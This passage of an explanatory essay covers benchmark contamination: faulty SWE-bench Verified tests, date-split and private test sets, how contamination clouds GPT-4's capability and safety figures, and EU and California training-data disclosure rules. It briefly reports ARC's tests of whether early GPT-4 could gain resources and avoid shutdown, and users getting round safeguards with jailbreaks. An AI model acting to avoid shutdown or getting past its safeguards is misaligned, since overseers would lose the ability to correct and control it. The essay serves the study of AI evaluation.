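OpenAI also found that some SWE-bench Verified tests rejected correct repairs, a fault unrelated to training data. According to the Chinese version of its announcement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks had the fault.

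These percentages correspond to about 138 tasks examined and 82 faulty ones, which make up 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model could pass a faulty task only by matching details of the original repair that the bug report did not mention, a model with no prior knowledge of the repairs should have scored no more than about 84%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 97.00% by September 2026. A system with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

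Memorisation is one possible reason. But a faulty test may reject only some correct repairs, and a strong model could often choose an acceptable one by following the project's usual style. The 97% therefore doesn't measure how much these systems remembered, but it does show that a high score on this benchmark had become very hard to interpret. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well.

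### Problems that keep their date

Test designers can also plan for contamination from the start. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects programming problems from contest sites and records when each one appeared. Users then test a model on only the problems published after its training cutoff. This is a systematic version of the comparison that Horace He improvised with twenty problems. The first version of LiveCodeBench had 400 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. One DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, which suggested that its training data contained some of the earlier problems.

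The main weakness of testing a model on problems published after its training cutoff is that there are few of them. At LiveCodeBench's original rate of about 33 problems a month, a model with a mid-2026 cutoff could be tested in December on roughly five months of problems, or about 165. If the model solves half of them, the margin of error is nearly 8 percentage points. For a single difficulty level containing a third of the problems, it is about 13 points. Developers often announce new models with improvements smaller than that.

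The usable problems also change with every model. If one model scores 60% on problems from spring and its successor scores 65% on those from autumn, the autumn problems may just have been easier. Testing both models on the autumn problems solves this, but only while the older model is still available.

Testers also have to trust the developer's stated cutoff. GPT-4's training included a little material from after its official cutoff, and a developer could add recent contest problems during post-training without changing the date it announces. Modern systems that search the web can also look up a published solution during the test.

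Test sets made of dated problems are still useful for checking results from older benchmarks. Kadam tested ten techniques meant to improve the quality of AI-written code, such as having the model revise a program after an automatic inspection. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, almost all of them made the two strongest models less accurate, in one case by nearly 10 percentage points. On contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs, none of the techniques made a clear difference.

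Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, which is probably contaminated and on which the best models already score close to 100%. The revisions may have replaced good memorised programs with worse new ones, and scores that high also have far more room to fall than to rise. But the new contests have few problems, so a moderate loss there could have gone unnoticed.

### Questions kept private

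Testers who keep their questions secret don't have to keep writing new ones that postdate each model's training data. HellaSwag has both private and public questions, and GPT-4's nearly equal scores on the two sets were among the best evidence against contamination in OpenAI's technical report. A private set can stay useful for years, and testers can give the same questions to old and new models.

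When a benchmark's questions are private, readers must trust whoever holds them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned and kept largely private, shows how this can go wrong. In January 2025, after OpenAI had announced a high score on it, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers had assumed that the company being tested had not seen the questions. Epoch AI was also preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not receive, which is a better safeguard than a verbal agreement.

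Keeping test questions secret becomes less effective once the test is used. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. The developer may promise to delete them or not to train on them, but outsiders cannot check whether it keeps that promise. The developer would not receive the official answers, though its staff or a stronger model could work many of them out.

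Another option is to ask about things that nobody could know beforehand. RepliQA, one of the benchmarks in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, uses questions about invented facts, so a model has to find the answers in the text it receives. This works well for reading comprehension, at least until the questions enter training data. It is much less suitable for medicine or law, where a test must measure knowledge of the real world.

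Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Any programmer could have counted the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, as OpenAI did, because the tasks and their tests were public. If a sixth of the questions in a private set had wrong answers, an outsider would see only that every model scored lower than expected. The holder can address this by having experts with no stake in the scores inspect the questions in confidence, and by publishing the number of faults they find.

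## What did the secrecy about training data mean for judging GPT-4's risks?

People used GPT-4's scores to judge how useful the model would be to a lawyer or a programmer, but also how dangerous it was and how dangerous its successors might be. Doubts about the scores therefore affected the debate about risk, though not always in the direction people expected.

### From a test score to a judgement of risk

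The argument has five steps:

1. The harm a model could do depends partly on what it can do. A model that cannot write working code cannot write a working computer virus.
2. In March 2023, outsiders judged GPT-4's abilities partly from the scores OpenAI published.
3. The meaning of a score depends on whether the model had seen the questions in training.
4. Only OpenAI could search the training data for the questions.
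5. Outsiders' judgements of GPT-4's risks therefore depended partly on OpenAI's word.

The reasoning is sound, but its strength depends on the word "partly" in the second step. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could also give it a task and look at the result. The table shows what such tests could and could not settle.

| OpenAI's claim | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
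| GPT-4 does well on exams | Its accuracy on the same questions or on new ones | How many of the questions were in the training data |
| The base model scored 67.0% on HumanEval | The score of the released version | The base model's score |
| GPT-4 answers far fewer forbidden requests than GPT-3.5 | Both models' replies to requests the outsiders wrote | The size of the fall on OpenAI's own prompts |
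| An early version gave dangerous answers that the released version refuses | The released version's refusals | The early version's answers |
| OpenAI predicted some HumanEval results in advance | Nothing | The forecast and the smaller models behind it |

The secrecy made little difference to a company deciding whether GPT-4 could sort its customer emails, because the company could try the model on those emails. It was a bigger problem for a government trying to work out how quickly AI was improving, since the government had no access to the forecasts or the base model. Most outsiders also couldn't start testing until after 14 March, when OpenAI had already decided that the model was safe enough to release.

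### Errors in both directions

Memorised answers can make a model look more able than it is. This was documented on Codeforces, where GPT-4 solved about 81% of easy problems from before its training cutoff and 12% of later ones.

The same error could lead people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others. In an invented example, a government agency gives a model 50 published exercises in breaking into computers, and the model solves 40, mostly because solutions were in its training data. The agency concludes that the model could break into systems nobody has written about, and so overestimates the danger from criminals who use it. A bank sees the same score and relies on the model to check the bank's software for weaknesses. It underestimates the danger of relying on a tool that will miss any new weakness.

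Memorised safety questions can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a test consists of 100 harmful requests, and 80 of them were in the post-training data together with suitable refusals. The model refuses all 80, but only 12 of the 20 it has not seen, so it scores 92%. On new requests it fails 40% of the time, five times its 8% failure rate on the whole test. The failure rate on new requests is the one that matters, because people who want to misuse a model can keep rewording a request until one version works.

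It would also be a mistake to explain every success as recall. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* thanked them with the words "Expose the parrot!", but they had claimed only that GPT-4 memorised solutions at least partly and that its exam results were a poor guide to real work. Someone who took GPT-4 for a parrot would not have predicted its score of 92.3% on GSM1k, a set of newly written school maths problems. Similarly, an official who had seen only Horace He's result might have doubted that GPT-4 could write a convincing fraudulent email to a named person. That task needs fluent writing and a familiar pattern, and GPT-4 was good at both.

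For some risks, it hardly matters whether a model recalls an answer or reasons its way to it. A model that repeats a published recipe for a poison is as useful to a poisoner as one that works the recipe out. OpenAI treated this as a main concern about weapons in the system card, its published account of GPT-4's risks, safety tests and safeguards. It thought the model could save people time by finding public but obscure information and explaining it to non-experts. Because this danger comes from memorisation, a list of the scientific papers in GPT-4's training data would have been direct evidence about it, independent of any test score.

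### Did contamination spoil the HumanEval forecast?

OpenAI also used HumanEval, its set of 164 short programming problems, to test whether it could predict a model's abilities before training it. It wrote that such predictions "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment". A developer who knows in advance that its next model will be much better at programming can prepare safeguards or decide not to train it. But OpenAI's substring match had flagged a quarter of HumanEval as contaminated.

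The forecast used a model's pass rate on each problem, which is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this curve to smaller models:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

*C* is the compute used in training, and *α* and *k* are positive numbers that the fit determines. As compute rises, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate climbs towards 100%. For an invented example, suppose a small model has a typical pass rate of 10%, which makes the left-hand side about 2.30. If the left-hand side falls by 30% for every tenfold increase in compute, a model with 1,000 times the compute would have a left-hand side of 2.30 × 0.7^3, or about 0.79, which is a typical pass rate of 45%.

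OpenAI based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

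OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's score on these problems, and contamination does not change that. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had predicted programming ability or a mixture of ability and recall. The answer depends on what was in the smaller models' training data.

If the smaller models used to forecast GPT-4's HumanEval score had trained on the same text as GPT-4, they could have memorised some of the same solutions. Larger models generally memorise more, so the curve fitted to their scores would have included the growth in recall with compute. The forecast could then be accurate for HumanEval but too optimistic about new problems.

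The smaller models may instead have trained on much less text. Developers often increase a model's size and its data by similar factors, so a model trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would have used about 1/32 as much data. Such a model would probably have missed a web page that appeared only once in GPT-4's data. Contamination would then have helped GPT-4 much more than the models used for the forecast, and GPT-4 should have beaten the prediction. It did not, and it fell short on the easiest group. This would be mild evidence that contamination made little difference, although the forecast could have been too high for some other reason, which would have hidden the effect. OpenAI did not disclose how much text the smaller models were trained on.

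The damage is probably small in either case, because removing the flagged problems lowered GPT-4's overall HumanEval score by only about 1.4 percentage points. OpenAI could have settled most of the doubt by repeating the forecast on the unflagged problems alone, but nobody else could do this without access to the smaller models.

OpenAI made a second forecast that avoided the problem. It predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. That forecast was also accurate, and it used models with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But loss is hard to interpret, because nobody can tell from the figure alone whether a model can write a virus.

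For safety decisions, the forecast's main weakness was its narrow scope rather than contamination. Writing short Python functions is far from any dangerous task, and a smooth curve for one ability does not guarantee a smooth curve for another. OpenAI gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse at it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier line would have given the wrong prediction. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

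### Benchmarks and expert testers in the risk findings

OpenAI used both automatic tests and human testers to assess GPT-4's risks. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, tried to make the model behave dangerously. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether early versions could act on their own to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

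| Finding | Source of the evidence | Possible effect of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text in 0.73% of outputs, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 | RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark | Could have raised or lowered the figure |
| Large gain in truthfulness after post-training | TruthfulQA, a public benchmark | Could have overstated the gain |
| 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests | OpenAI's own prompts | Could have overstated safety |
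| 19 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 on factual questions | OpenAI's internal tests | Could have overstated accuracy, but less likely with private questions |
| An early version gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical | Expert testers | Little |
| Early versions could not copy themselves and survive unaided | ARC's tests | Little |

TruthfulQA is the most doubtful case. Its questions invite common but false answers, such as that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, while the post-trained model was much better. Most of the improvement therefore appeared after post-training, but OpenAI said in a footnote that it had not checked the post-training data for TruthfulQA questions.

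The gain could still be real, since post-training was supposed to make the model more truthful and a large gain is what we would expect if it worked. GPT-4 also got some questions wrong. Asked about a guitarist named Elvis whose father was an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins, a mistake it would have been less likely to make if it had memorised the answers. One question proves little, but the concern here rests on a missing check rather than any positive sign of contamination.

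The same gap affects the figure for forbidden requests. OpenAI said it did not search the post-training data because that data was unlikely to contain any particular question. This reasoning is sound enough for a biology exam but much less convincing for a request such as "How can I create a bomb?", because OpenAI designed part of the post-training to teach the model to refuse such requests. Even without exact copies, the test prompts may have resembled the training prompts more closely than a determined criminal's requests would. OpenAI acknowledged that users could still get round its safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written for that purpose.

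Contamination could make a model look either better or worse on RealToxicityPrompts, which gives the model the beginning of a sentence from the web and measures how offensive its continuation is. A model that had memorised the original sentences would reproduce their insults and look more toxic than it was. Post-training on similar openings would make it look less toxic.

OpenAI also used MMLU to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% sure of its answers, about 80% of them are right. The base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model much less so. Memorised questions could have made the base model look better calibrated than it was, since it would have been both confident and right about them. But they don't explain the decline well, because both versions had learned from the same pre-training data.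 Possible contamination therefore does little to weaken the warning to users that the released model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

Contamination affects expert testing less because testers can invent requests and follow up on the replies. According to the system card, cybersecurity testers found that GPT-4 could write convincing deceptive messages and explain some weaknesses in short programs, but was poor at writing code to exploit those weaknesses. Memorisation does not easily explain failures like this one or the one in ARC's tests, because it normally makes a model look more capable.

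Expert testing also has weaknesses. It covers few cases, and another expert might get a different result. ARC did not test the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further for its tasks, so its finding was preliminary. Experts' prompts also lose their value as tests once a developer learns from them. OpenAI used the testers' work to collect more training data on refusing requests about dangerous chemicals, then published a chemistry prompt that an early version had answered and the released version refused. The two responses show that OpenAI had changed how the model responded to this prompt, but testers needed prompts that had played no part in the training to find out how well the change carried over to other requests.

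### Opposite lessons about AI danger

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited OpenAI's technical report and Microsoft's study of an early version of GPT-4 as evidence that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

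Narayanan and Kapoor replied a week later that the letter had taken OpenAI's claims at face value. They argued that exaggerating the model's powers distracted from harm AI was already doing, such as leading people to rely on inaccurate tools. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they had called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched", but had also urged people to work on "the many risks of language models".

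The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with much of the scepticism but signed the letter anyway. He argued that a system did not have to be very intelligent to be dangerous, because an unreliable one could do serious damage if enough people used it.

The three positions differ more about what makes AI dangerous than about GPT-4's scores. Inflated scores would be a reason to worry less, or at least later, about systems surpassing people, but to worry more about people trusting a system that does not deserve it.

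The exam scores were weak evidence that GPT-4 could compete with people at general tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right to object. Even the bar exam percentile fell from about the 90th to the 62nd when Martínez compared GPT-4 with first-time candidates. But the letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the speed of improvement mattered more to its argument than the level GPT-4 had reached. Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the improvement over GPT-3.5, because the gain was also large on the bar exam, where OpenAI flagged no questions as contaminated.

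GPT-4's failures in the contamination studies were a poor guide to the risks of its successors. It solved hardly any new Codeforces problems in 2023, but two and a half years later OpenAI's models solved every problem at the world finals for university programming teams.

### How much did OpenAI need to withhold?

OpenAI had cited both competition and safety as reasons for its secrecy, and the safety reason deserves more credit than many critics gave it. If a powerful model is dangerous, so are instructions for building one, and publishing them could help less careful developers. The system card also described a fear that companies would neglect safety as they raced each other. OpenAI had people forecast how its release decisions might speed up the race, and listed "acceleration forecasting" among the contributions to GPT-4. Publishing the entire dataset would also have caused other problems,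 such as exposing personal information.

These arguments support secrecy about the method and the full dataset, but not about whether a particular exam was in the data. Knowing that 39% of the LSAT questions matched something in GPT-4's training text would not help a rival build a better model. OpenAI evidently agreed to some extent, since it published that figure.

Disclosing the training data would not have settled the contamination question, though critics sometimes wrote as though it would. Narayanan and Kapoor blamed the secrecy for their inability to answer the question "with certainty". With the data, they could have counted exact copies of test questions and looked for reworded ones, but they would still have had to decide which rewordings counted. They would also have needed to test GPT-4 on new questions to find out how much it had gained from the copies.

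As a compromise, OpenAI could have let an independent group search the training data on OpenAI's computers, using the group's own method, and publish only the results for each test. Readers would then have had to trust a group with no stake in the scores instead of OpenAI, and OpenAI's rivals would have learned almost nothing. The same group could have checked whether the safety prompts used to test for dangerous abilities overlapped with the post-training data.

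### What must developers disclose in the European Union?

Since 2023, the European Union has passed the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026), the office can also gain access to models and restrict their availability on the market.

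Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary of the training data. OpenAI withdrew the 2023 versions of GPT-4 from its ordinary interface before that deadline, so it may never publish a summary for them.

The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training, which is an improvement on OpenAI's 2023 contamination check. But the European Commission requires far too little detail to reveal a test set. A developer has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public training data of its type, such as text or images. For a model trained on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. At about 100 tokens per question, MMLU has 1.6 million tokens, so it would have to be almost 20,000 times larger before the developer had to name it.

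In the template, a developer lists the top 10% of the websites it collected pages from itself, ranked by how much content they supplied. This list might well include GitHub, where the HumanEval problems and solutions are public. That would tell readers only that HumanEval could have been in the training data. The AI Office will not confirm whether it was, because it does not check whether a developer used a specific work.

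The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used protected content from a particular website. Benchmark creators could partly get around this secrecy by asking about the site that hosts their questions. But the scheme is voluntary, and they would need to make separate requests about copies on other sites.

Developers have published less than the template requests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its summary for the model named only one dataset, Common Crawl, which is a free archive of web pages. OpenAI described types of site, such as research repositories and legal resources, but did not list websites. It also reported that models may generate training examples for purposes including safety and "evaluation", but did not say whether those examples resemble any published test.

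Other companies have been similarly vague. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had identified the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not the version they used. The version would be particularly useful for studying contamination, because Common Crawl releases its archive in dated editions that anyone can download and search for test questions. A match would not prove that the model was trained on the question, since the developer might have filtered it out.

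The lab's running assessment, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The lab mainly cares whether people can use a summary to defend their legal rights, so a summary with a good grade would not necessarily help anyone check a benchmark. The lab notes that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

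Testers benefit most from knowing the latest date of data collection. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release. A time-split test with problems published after that date should be safe from contamination. Because the date also covers post-training, it is a stricter limit than the cutoff OpenAI announced for GPT-4. However, OpenAI's wording is a little loose, since it stated that "some data" dated from no later than 6 August when it would have been clearer to say that all of it did.

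### What must developers disclose in California?

California's AB 2013 required developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including GPT-4, to publish documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items for a "high-level summary", including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and the period in which the developer collected them.

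AB 2013 is less useful for detecting contamination because its definition of "train" includes testing and validating a system. A developer that listed every dataset might therefore include HumanEval because it had properly used the benchmark for testing. Readers would not know whether the model had also learned from the answers.

OpenAI named no datasets in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which consists of a few general paragraphs covering all its systems together. The summary reports "trillions of tokens" of content and says data collection has run from about 2018 to the present. It is less informative about GPT-4 than the 2023 technical report, which at least gave a training cutoff. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic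 as broad and lacking details of particular datasets.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block this law, arguing in part that it would expose trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has supported the law, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs more information about how companies build AI systems. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

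A newer Californian law, SB 53, deals with risk more directly. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to report whether the test questions used in an assessment were in the training data.

On this narrow point, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed more about GPT-4 in 2023 than any of these laws would have required, publishing the share of flagged questions for each exam and describing its method. Developers can still choose to do this for safety tests. In the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company records that it revised the alignment section six days after publication to clarify which tests it had constructed after training. The model cannot have memorised those tests, so readers learn more about contamination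 from this detail than from the entire EU summary for the same model.
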